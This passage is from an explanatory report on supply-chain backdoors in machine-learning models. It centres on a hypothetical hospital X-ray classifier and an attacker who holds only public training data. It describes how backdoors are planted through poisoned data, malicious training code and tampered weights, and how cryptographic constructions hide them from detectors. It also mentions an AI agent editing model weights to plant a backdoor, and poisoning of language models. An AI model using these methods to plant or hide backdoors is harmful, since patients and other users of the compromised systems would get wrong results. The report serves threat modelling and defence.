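# Supply-chain backdoors when the attacker has only the public part of the training data

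## What a supply-chain backdoor is and what its attacker may know

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern known to the attacker, and the model works normally on all other inputs. A supply-chain backdoor arrives with something the developer took from outside, such as a public dataset, a pretrained model, a software library or a finished model file, so the attacker need not break into the developer's own systems.

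Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier on 100,000 labelled images to sort chest X-rays into "normal" and several diseases. The group downloaded 80,000 of the images from public collections, and these are the public part of its training data. The other 20,000 come from its own patients and are the private part, which nobody outside the group has seen. An attacker wants the classifier to label diseased chests "normal" whenever a small bright mark appears in the corner of the image. An applicant for life insurance might pay for this. The mark is the trigger, and "normal" is the attacker's target class.

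*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two better-known attacks, adversarial examples and cruder sabotage of training data. An adversarial example is a small perturbation that misleads an unaltered model, so its form depends on that model. A backdoor trigger can be almost any pattern the attacker chooses, because the model has learned to respond to it. Cruder sabotage lowers the model's overall accuracy, which the owner notices, whereas a backdoored model passes the owner's tests because the test images don't contain the trigger.

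Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its true class, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and t for the target class. Then:

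clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same formulas, but computes the attack success rate over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. That would seriously distort the hospital group's results. Suppose the group tests a clean model, which ignores the mark, on 1,000 marked images, 600 normal and 400 diseased. If the model classifies 90% of the normal images and 10% of the diseased ones as normal, it calls 540 + 40 = 580 images normal. The attack success rate is then 58% over all the images but 10% over the diseased ones, even though there was no attack.

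### BadNets and its two scenarios

Supply-chain backdoors go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls the *BadNets* attack the first backdoor poisoning attack. The paper has two scenarios that differ a good deal in what the attacker knows.

In the first, a user hands the training of a network to an outside firm. The user fixes the architecture (the number, size and kind of layers) and accepts the result only if it reaches a required accuracy on validation images that the firm never sees. Within those limits the dishonest trainer can do anything, including adding mislabelled images, changing the learning rate or setting the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. Their backdoored network gave the intended wrong label to more than 99% of digits carrying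 the trigger, while its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network. Their network for US traffic signs classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

In the second scenario, the user downloads a pretrained model from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger appeared, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes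 from a strengthened version, which scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. These figures measure lost accuracy rather than attack success, because the trigger made the Swedish model misclassify signs but did not make it choose a class the attacker had picked.

The dishonest trainer in the first scenario comes close to what the literature treats as the worst case, a fully informed attacker who knows the training data or its distribution, the architecture and the training procedure. The attacker in the second scenario knows the model they uploaded but has no control over what the user does with it. The gap between 90% and a 13-point loss of accuracy doesn't show how much that ignorance weakens the attack, because the images, the classes and the retrained layers also changed between the two scenarios.

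Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained pretrained models. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, 22 of the linked model pages listed no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and nobody mentioned the mismatch in its 24 comments.

### Along the supply chain

Gao and colleagues list six points at which a backdoor can enter: training code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning among several parties, and the model after deployment. The hospital group trains alone and on its own machines, so outsourced training and collaborative learning do not apply. A backdoor could still enter through the public data, the pretrained model, the training code or the finished model.

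With public data, the attacker adds altered images to a collection, or alters images already there, and waits for someone to download them. Planting altered examples in data that someone else will train on is called data poisoning. The attacker has the same view of the collection as any other visitor. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) assumes such an attacker, who has some of the training data but no access to the model or training details.

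The other three routes are forms of model tampering, which means changing a model's weights, architecture or training code instead of only its training data. An attacker who supplies a pretrained model can tamper with it before the developer receives it, but how much of the tampering reaches patients depends on what the developer does with the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes a user who deploys the supplied model as it is, one who fine-tunes it (continues its training on new data), and one who keeps only the architecture and retrains every weight from scratch. Full retraining discards whatever the attacker hid in the weights, so only a backdoor built into the architecture could survive it.

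An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who compromises the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the architectures that people are likely to use, but can't see the training images, the settings or the resulting model. The malicious code makes triggered examples from whatever images pass through it. If the hospital group installed this code, it would make triggered examples from the 20,000 private X-rays, even though the attacker had never seen one.

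At the end of the chain is the finished file. The attacker in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) knows something of the intended task, downloads an open model that handles images and text, has a commercial AI agent edit its weights, and publishes the result under a plausible name. An insider could do the same to a model already in use. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) gives its attacker the model's structure and parameters but neither its training data nor data of identical distribution, on the ground that model owners mostly train on private material they will not release. (Its backdoor responds to a particular person's face, so nobody has to add a mark.)

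| Entry point | What the attacker can change | What the attacker must know | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Images in the public part, and sometimes their labels | The task and its classes | The private part, the architecture, the training settings |
| Pretrained model | Weights and structure of the model from which the developer starts | That model; usually something about the later task or its data | The private part, the developer's training settings, any layers the developer adds |
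| Training code | The computation that drives the weight updates | The task, the kind of data, the range of likely architectures | Both parts of the data, the architecture chosen, the settings, the trained model |
| Finished model file | Weights and structure after training | The architecture and weights, which are in the file; something about the task | Both parts of the data, most training settings |

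Gao and colleagues rate the attack success rate as "very high" for outsourced training and "medium" for both pretrained models and data collection, which fits the idea that attackers with more control and knowledge succeed more often. However, their ratings are qualitative and pool experiments with very different aims. They also regard the code attacker as needing the least and potentially reaching the most victims, so the relation is not simple.

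### Knowledge is separate from capability

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who can change more does not necessarily know more, although people often assume so. An attacker who writes a malicious loss function has great power over training but knows almost nothing about it. A radiologist who once worked for the hospital group might know its data and network well but be unable to alter either.

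NIST classifies attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. The capabilities include control over training data, the model, source code and test-time inputs. A backdoor attack normally requires control over test-time inputs as well, since someone has to add the trigger, such as a mark on an X-ray. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system, except perhaps its answers to queries. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

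That middle category is too broad to be much help here. It includes both someone who has the trained model without the data and someone who has most of the data without the model. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, divide it by grading an attacker separately on the input features they know, the learning algorithm they know, the training examples they hold and the features they can modify. They ask whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known part is enough to train a good classifier. They were considering malware detectors, which may rely on private or scarce samples, but the question also applies to a hospital.

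*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers might collude, has a category that fits this attacker almost exactly. It classifies an attacker's knowledge of the training data into four levels: no access, no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap. Its example of partial overlap is a partly public training set. It classifies knowledge of the model separately. An outsider who has downloaded the 80,000 public X-rays but knows nothing about the network the hospital group will train has "partial overlap" for the data and "no access" for the model.

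### The public-data attacker, stated formally

Call that outsider the public-data attacker: someone who has some or all of the public part, none of the private part, and no knowledge of the architecture or training settings. Let D_pub be the public part and D_priv the private part. Let a be the architecture and h the training settings, the choices that govern training or fine-tuning, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which layers the developer updates. Left alone, the developer obtains

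f = Train(D_pub ∪ D_priv, a, h).

The attacker holds a set S ⊆ D_pub. From S alone the attacker settles on a trigger T, a target class t and an alteration M at one of the entry points, and the developer ends up with a different model, f_M. Let P be the developer's own population, which for the hospital group means the patients whose X-rays it will actually read. The attack succeeds if, for images x with true class y from P,

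Pr[ f_M(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ] ≥ 1 − δ

Pr[ f_M(x) = y ] ≥ Pr[ f(x) = y ] − ε

where δ and ε are small. The first line asks for a high attack success rate and the second for clean accuracy close to that of the honest model.

The order of events matters as much as the inequalities. The attacker commits to a method before D_priv, a and h are chosen. The method should then succeed across the choices that a competent developer might plausibly make. It can't be required to succeed for every possible choice, because some networks are too small to learn the task, let alone a backdoor.

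It also matters that P is the developer's population, not the public one. The attacker can test the backdoor only on a surrogate, a model or dataset that stands in for the victim's own. Here the surrogate would be a guessed network trained on public X-rays from other hospitals. Suciu and colleagues point out that malicious examples may exploit gaps in the attacker's data that the victim's data fills, so the attacker overestimates the damage. Their experiments concern other attacks, but the reasoning applies to backdoors too. If the private images come from the same patients as the future inputs, the attacker lacks the images most similar to those on which the trigger has to work.

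Two other kinds of attacker differ from this one in what they have before they choose M. The fully informed attacker knows D_pub ∪ D_priv (or its distribution), a and h. The data-free attacker has no data from the victim's task, so S is empty. Suppose all three have the same power to alter the model and, apart from S, the data-free attacker knows no more than the public-data attacker. Then any attack that works without data also works for the public-data attacker, who can ignore the data, and any attack that works with public data also works for the fully informed attacker. So the public-data attacker needs separate study, rather than one of the simpler assumptions, only if public data makes the attack more effective than having no data, or if not knowing the private data, architecture and settings makes it less effective.

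### How an attacker can tamper with a model and not know its architecture

The definition seems to contradict itself when applied to model tampering, because anyone who can edit a finished model file can also open it and read its architecture. The attackers in TrojanMaxxing and in the trigger-free attack both know the architecture for this reason. An attacker who rewrites the hospital group's finished classifier without knowing its architecture is not realistic.

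An attacker who tampers before the victim starts training really does lack some knowledge of that training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker has to finish the malicious code before any particular victim has picked a network. The supplier of a pretrained model knows that model, but not which layers the hospital group will replace or how long it will train the rest. With an architectural backdoor, the attacker designed the structure and so knows a, but not the data or h, which the victim chooses.

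An attacker who fixes a method before gaining access may also lack knowledge of the victim. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious add-on for training software. Before installation, the add-on's maker knows the software, which is public, but nothing about a given victim's weights, architecture, data or settings. After installation, the add-on can access the number of layers, their dimensions and each batch of images as it passes through memory, but never the dataset as a whole. The formal model uses what the attacker knows before installation, because the method has to work on networks its designer has not seen. One way to achieve this is an add-on that adapts to the victim's network once installed.

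Even an attacker with the finished weights file may not know the training settings. Rahaman and colleagues note that developers who publish weights commonly withhold the training recipe. Not knowing the settings probably matters little if the edited file is used without further training. It matters more if a hospital downloads the file and fine-tunes it, because fine-tuning has its own settings h, which the attacker does not know.

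### How far private data dilutes altered public data

For data poisoning, the private part has one effect that needs only arithmetic. Say the attacker alters 1% of the public part. That is 800 of 80,000 images. The group then trains on all 100,000, of which the 800 make up 0.8%. In general, if the attacker alters a share r of the public part,

share of the whole = r × |D_pub| / (|D_pub| + |D_priv|).

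If a training set has 80,000 public images and 20,000 private ones, the dilution is slight: an attacker who alters 1% of the public images alters 0.8% of the whole set. Altering 1% of the whole set would take 1,000 images, or 1.25% of the public part. With 20,000 public images and 80,000 private ones, 1% of the public part is only 200 images, or 0.2% of the whole. The share is smaller still if the attacker can reach only one small collection among several.

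Whether such differences matter depends on what makes a backdoor work. Rahaman and colleagues say that conventional attacks usually require poisoning 5% to 10% of the training data. The hospital's attacker would then have to alter 5,000 to 10,000 images, or 6.25% to 12.5% of the public part, which is a lot to change unnoticed in a collection that other people use. But this requirement is not universal, and they cite it to motivate their own attack, which is designed to need less. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that success against large language models depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

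If X-ray classifiers behaved in the same way, the 800 altered images would be equally effective with or without the private 20,000, and dilution would offer no protection. It is far from certain that they do, because the experiments used text and a different kind of backdoor. That backdoor made the model useless on command, whereas this one would make a classifier assign X-rays of diseased chests to one chosen class.

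The formula also assumes that the group trains on its public and private images together. If it trains on the public images first and then fine-tunes on its own patients' images, the altered images are 1% of the first stage and absent from the second, and the attack depends on whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning on 20,000 clean examples. The formula doesn't apply to malicious training code, which can add the trigger to private images as easily as to public ones.

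## The view that defenders should assume a fully informed attacker

One view is that defenders should plan for a fully informed attacker rather than a public-data attacker. A defence that stops the fully informed attacker also stops a public-data attacker with the same power to alter the model, because the fully informed attacker can do everything the other can. Testing a defence only against the public-data attacker doesn't show that it would stop someone who knows more.

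Secrets also leak, often without the owner noticing. Radiologists, engineers, labelling contractors and perhaps a backup company have all handled the hospital group's 20,000 private X-rays. Any of them could copy the images, and nothing would be missing afterwards. The architecture is even harder to keep secret, because staff describe it in papers and job interviews, and an outsider could guess it from the few designs that most people use. If the group's defence depends on the attacker lacking the images or the architecture, it stops working once they leak, and the group can't tell when that happens.

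*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence in which the developer adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger change. The developer could respond by adding more noise, but that makes the model worse on ordinary inputs.

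### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An enemy can learn how a cipher works from lost equipment or from a clerk who changes sides. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher system takes far longer. Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system", and cryptographers still design encryption on that assumption.

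Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to backdoors requires deciding what counts as the key. A good key is short, random, known to very few people and easy to replace. The private X-rays have none of these properties, partly because many people need to see them and the group can't easily replace them after a leak. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the private data, the architecture and the training settings are all part of the system, not the key, so the defender should assume that the attacker has them. Random numbers that the defender draws afresh, for instance to choose which images to test, are closer to a key.

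In their theory of undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues apply the principle to the attacker as well. They assume the detector knows exactly how the attack works and lacks only the attacker's secret key. They then ask whether the attacker can still hide the backdoor when both sides know all the methods.

### What "undetectable" means

In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, a client pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier with two classes. An honest firm runs an algorithm called Train. A dishonest firm runs Backdoor, which has access to the same data and returns a classifier and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient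 if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

Their guarantees differ in what the detector can examine. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a hospital using a vendor's website. Under white-box undetectability, it also has the complete model, including its weights. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the defender can see, whereas NIST uses them for what an attacker knows.

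### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update came from the manufacturer. The signer produces signatures with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing a valid one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as a message followed by a possible signature, and add a component to the classifier that checks the signature. On almost every input the check fails, and the classifier gives its original answer. When the check succeeds, the added component decides the answer. In their example, a dishonest firm trains a loan classifier for a bank. It then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as changes to the last digits of the requested amount.

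Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, so the bank's accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The construction works on any classifier and needs no training data, so this famous result about powerful attackers applies as much to an attacker with no data as to a fully informed one.

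However, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so someone who opened the file might notice it. They show that a four-layer network can carry out one such check, but they can't prove that it would look like an ordinary trained network. They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that gradient descent no longer changes it. Fine-tuning would then fail to remove the backdoor, but a developer would probably investigate why it had no effect at all.

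### A hidden direction in random weights

A backdoor is easier to hide from someone who can read the weights if those weights are supposed to look random. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed during training.

In one version, each hidden unit i has a weight vector g_i with d entries, one for each number in the input. The unit multiplies the input by these weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU unit). The classifier averages the units and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer draws the entries of g_i independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, I). The attacker draws from a slightly different distribution:

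g_i ~ N(0, I + θ ν νᵀ)

Here ν is a secret direction, a vector of length 1 with only a few non-zero entries (fewer than about √d), and θ is the extra variance along it. If θ were 0.5, the weights would have variance 1.5 along ν and variance 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The honest weight vectors, plotted as points, form a round cloud, while the attacker's form a cloud stretched slightly along ν.

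The trigger is a multiple of ν added to the input. Because the weights vary more along ν, the trigger spreads out the units' sums. A ReLU unit turns negative sums into zero and keeps positive ones, so a wider spread raises the average output. If the average rises above the threshold, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". This backdoor cannot change "yes" to "no".

The stretched cloud is hard to spot because ν could involve any small subset of the d coordinates, and with about as many weight vectors as coordinates, chance alone stretches a cloud in many directions. Telling the two clouds apart is called Sparse PCA detection, and researchers believe, based on the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can do it in this range. In the planted clique problem, each pair among n people know each other with probability one half. Someone may then secretly pick a group much smaller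 than √n and introduce all its members to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened.

The other white-box version uses cosines instead of ReLUs. The weights fall into evenly spaced bands along the secret direction, and adding the key to an input flips the sign of every unit, which flips the answer. Detecting the bands is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this version with ordinary numerical software. They tested weights and outputs and detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. They did not reproduce the hardness argument, and passing a chosen set of tests is a much weaker result than resisting every efficient test.

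In both versions the attacker runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker must know the architecture, because the altered weights have to imitate the ones an honest trainer would draw. But the secret direction comes from a random draw that doesn't involve the data, so knowing the data doesn't help hide it. If the hospital group used such a network, a malicious library that supplied its random numbers could plant the backdoor without access to any X-rays. However, a hospital's classifier would normally have many layers, all of which would change during training.

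### Sparse Backdoor and its clean reference

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, took the hidden sparse direction into pretrained image classifiers of the kinds that people use in practice. Their attacker knows the data distribution and the architecture, can change any weight, and publishes the altered model for others to download. The attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn an image's features into a class. Write w for one of the original columns of weights, η for random noise, s for a secret sparse direction and ξ for a random number. The proof compares two models:

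clean reference: w + η

backdoored model: w + η + ξ s

The trigger pushes an image's features along s, and the altered layers carry that signal to the target class. Telling the two models apart amounts to Sparse PCA detection, so if the same conjecture holds, no efficient detector can do it reliably.

Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a clean reference, which is the original model with noise added to its last layer. One objection is that honest developers don't usually add such noise. They reply that nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights, so there is no natural standard of comparison. Under their assumptions, the noise leaves the model's classifications unchanged on almost all inputs, so a sound detector must pass the noisy model as clean. A detector that passes it can't reliably catch the backdoored one.

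That works against a detector that must never flag a harmless model. A hospital doesn't need its detector to meet that standard. It could reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, harmless or not, and the theorem doesn't rule out a test for such noise. If the original model is public, the hospital could also compare the file it received with the original.

Accuracy is another clue. Choudhary and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ConvNet and ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT) on images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and averaged the results over ten runs.

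| Images | Model | Original's clean accuracy | Backdoored model's clean accuracy | Triggered images sent to the target class by the original | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
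| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The noisy reference models stayed within 0.2 points of the originals' accuracy, while the backdoored convolutional networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points. Counting mistakes on clean images is an efficient test, so a defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often identify those networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies as the layers grow ever wider and guarantees nothing at any particular size. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so accuracy would be much less useful for detecting backdoors in them. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing overall.

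Knowing the data and the architecture didn't make the attack reliable, either. On traffic signs, the attack success rate varied between runs with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. After Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers on a few hundred clean images, the rate stayed above 99% for ConvNet and ViT on CIFAR-10, but fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers.

The attacker uses knowledge of the data mainly to make the trigger work, by tuning it on clean sample images. The noise and the secret direction hide the trigger, and Choudhary and colleagues note that the argument for this doesn't depend on the task. An attacker with worse images might therefore have a less effective trigger that is just as well hidden.

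### Undetectable whatever the computing power

All these guarantees assume a detector with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) drops that assumption for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

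The attacker picks a secret vector z with entries of +1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. A is so close to an ordinary random matrix that no detector can gain an advantage much above √(m/n), where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. For a layer that compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The attacker again changes only the random numbers, not the training data.

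Since Az is almost zero, the backdoor's owner can add z to any input x to produce a different input for which the model gives almost the same output, but can't steer the model to a chosen class. If the hospital group's classifier had this backdoor, adding z to an X-ray of a diseased chest would barely change the diagnosis, so the insurance applicant would gain nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that pairs like x and x + z could still cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. An honest developer could also use z to prove who trained the model.

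They also criticise the earlier work for not asking what someone without the key could do. For the cosine-based backdoor, they report that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than one who has it. The ReLU version seems open to a similar criticism. In an honest random ReLU network, the average output grows with the length of the input, so lengthening the input in any direction also pushes "no" towards "yes".

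### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

These results depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

| Construction | Assumption | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Outsiders could forge signatures and find the backdoor's inputs |
| Cosine network | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | The proof that the weights look honest |
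| ReLU network | Planted clique is hard | The proof that the weights look honest |
| Sparse Backdoor | Sparse PCA detection is hard, which planted clique supports | The proof that the model looks like its noisy reference |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Lattice problems are hard | The owner's advantage over outsiders; the backdoor stays hidden |

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and the hypothesis held that solving it takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

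None of the constructions in the table assumes this hypothesis. Their main theorems require only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential time but still far slower than polynomial time. Choudhary and colleagues already acknowledge subexponential algorithms for Sparse PCA. The refutation alone therefore does not disprove these assumptions.

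The new results could still lead to faster attacks on related problems. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to work out what they imply for some structured forms of Learning With Errors, a lattice-based problem. The resulting algorithm takes subexponential time if a theorem from the new preprints holds, but Smart does not claim a practical attack.

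Lattice problems underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and AI companies have reported progress in this area too. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes an Anthropic algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind such encryption, but sees no immediate threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Government agencies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The NSA advised moving to post-quantum encryption at once, which suggests that it still trusts lattice problems. Overturning the undetectability proofs would require an efficient algorithm for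 the underlying problems, which goes well beyond what these accounts describe.

### Which risks to address first

Kerckhoffs's principle is useful in cryptography partly because some ciphers appear to meet it, so an engineer can assume the attacker knows everything but the key and still choose a cipher that works. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. They point to remedies that don't rely on detection, such as checking the training computation and supplying the random numbers oneself. That is good advice for a client deciding whether to outsource training.

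The hospital group instead has to decide what to secure first. It trains its own model but relies on public images, a pretrained network and other people's software, and it can't secure everything at once. If it assumes a fully informed attacker at every entry point, they all look dangerous and it has no reason to start with one over another.

To rank the risks, the group also has to estimate how likely someone is to try each attack. Suppose an insider who knows everything would succeed 99% of the time, but the chance of one trying in a given year is 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that an outsider who alters public X-rays would succeed only 40% of the time, but the chance of one trying is 1 in 100. The yearly chance of a working backdoor is then about 0.05% from the insider and 0.4% from the outsider, so the group should probably check its downloaded images before it tightens access to its servers.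 These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. But assuming a fully informed attacker would only raise the estimated success rates towards 100%, and the group would still have to estimate how likely anyone is to try.

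## The view that the realistic attacker sees only the public data

The opposing view is that a realistic attacker sees only the public data. Anyone can download the hospital group's 80,000 public X-rays, but seeing the 20,000 private ones requires breaking in, bribing someone or already working there. A study that gives the attacker all 100,000 therefore assumes access that few attackers have.

Some researchers who take this view conclude that backdoors are a bigger threat than people thought, because an attacker needs so little knowledge to plant one. Others conclude that published success rates are too high, because known attacks weaken when the attacker lacks part of the data. Nearly all the evidence for both conclusions comes from research on data poisoning.

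### An attacker who has seen nothing

Research on backdoor attacks has considered badly informed attackers almost from the start. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training set and can add only a few examples. The target is a face recognition system of the kind some companies use instead of badges. In the paper's main illustration, the system mistakes anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses for an employee with access to restricted rooms, while a different pair has no effect.

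When the trigger was a pattern, adding about 50 photographs to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough if the attacker only wanted the system to accept one specific image and close variations of it. Fifty photographs are about 0.008% of that training set, roughly a hundredth of the 0.8% that the hospital's attacker reaches by altering 800 public X-rays. But a face recogniser has a separate class for every person, so 50 photographs can be a large share of the target class. The hospital's "normal" class might contain tens of thousands of images, so 50 more would probably matter less there.

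Chen and colleagues assume an insider on the team that collects and labels the company's images, who can add a few photographs to the company's data but can't see the rest. At the hospital, this might be a clerk who files new X-rays into the private part. The public-data attacker is in nearly the reverse position, able to see the public images but not to change the private ones. The face recognition results show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the model or the data, but they leave open whether images planted in public collections would produce a backdoor that works on the hospital's own patients.

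The glasses are a physical trigger, so nobody has to edit the picture afterwards. Most later research has used digital patterns instead, as Dao, Doan and Wong point out in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. The insurance applicant might be able to wear a small metal object during the X-ray even without access to the hospital's image files.

### Attackers who know one class

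Later studies looked at attackers who know one class of the training data and nothing about the others. These attackers usually use clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct, since anyone checking the images might notice a diseased chest labelled "normal". The hospital's attacker would add the mark only to X-rays of healthy chests, which are already labelled "normal". A dirty-label attack adds the mark to other images as well and changes their labels to the target class.

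Most clean-label attacks once relied on the complete training set. *Narcissus* (2023) argues that an attacker often can't get it, because the data comes from various sources. According to *DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the Narcissus attacker trains a classifier on public images of other things, then adapts it using the target class's own training images and uses it as a surrogate for the victim's model.

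*FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes similar assumptions for speech recognition. The attacker has recordings from the target class only and makes up for the missing data with a separate speech dataset and a surrogate model, neither of which the victim uses. Across two datasets and four victim models, the attack success rate was above 95% in most cases. When the sound travelled through the air to a microphone one metre away, the rate fell to over 80% in a quiet room and over 60% in a noisy one.

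An attacker might have data from exactly one class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu, et al., 2025) gives the example of a plant classifier whose developer gets each species from a supplier in the region where it grows. Privacy rules can have the same effect if they allow only the provider of a class to see its data. In medicine, the attacker might have a public collection made up entirely of healthy volunteers.

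Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't have even some of the training images. The attacker knows the name of one class, such as "frog", and collects frog pictures elsewhere. They call the attack data-free, but in this report's terms it isn't, because pictures of frogs are data from the victim's task. They compared it with a simple square patch and with two older clean-label attacks that use the training data.

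| Victim's images | Altered images | Ma and colleagues' attack | Patch, labels changed | Patch, labels kept | Better of two attacks that use the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 50 of 50,000 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 0.4% | 16.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 everyday classes) | 25 of 100,000 | 77.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| TSRD (58 classes of traffic sign) | 20 of 4,173 | 73.4% | 41.3% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

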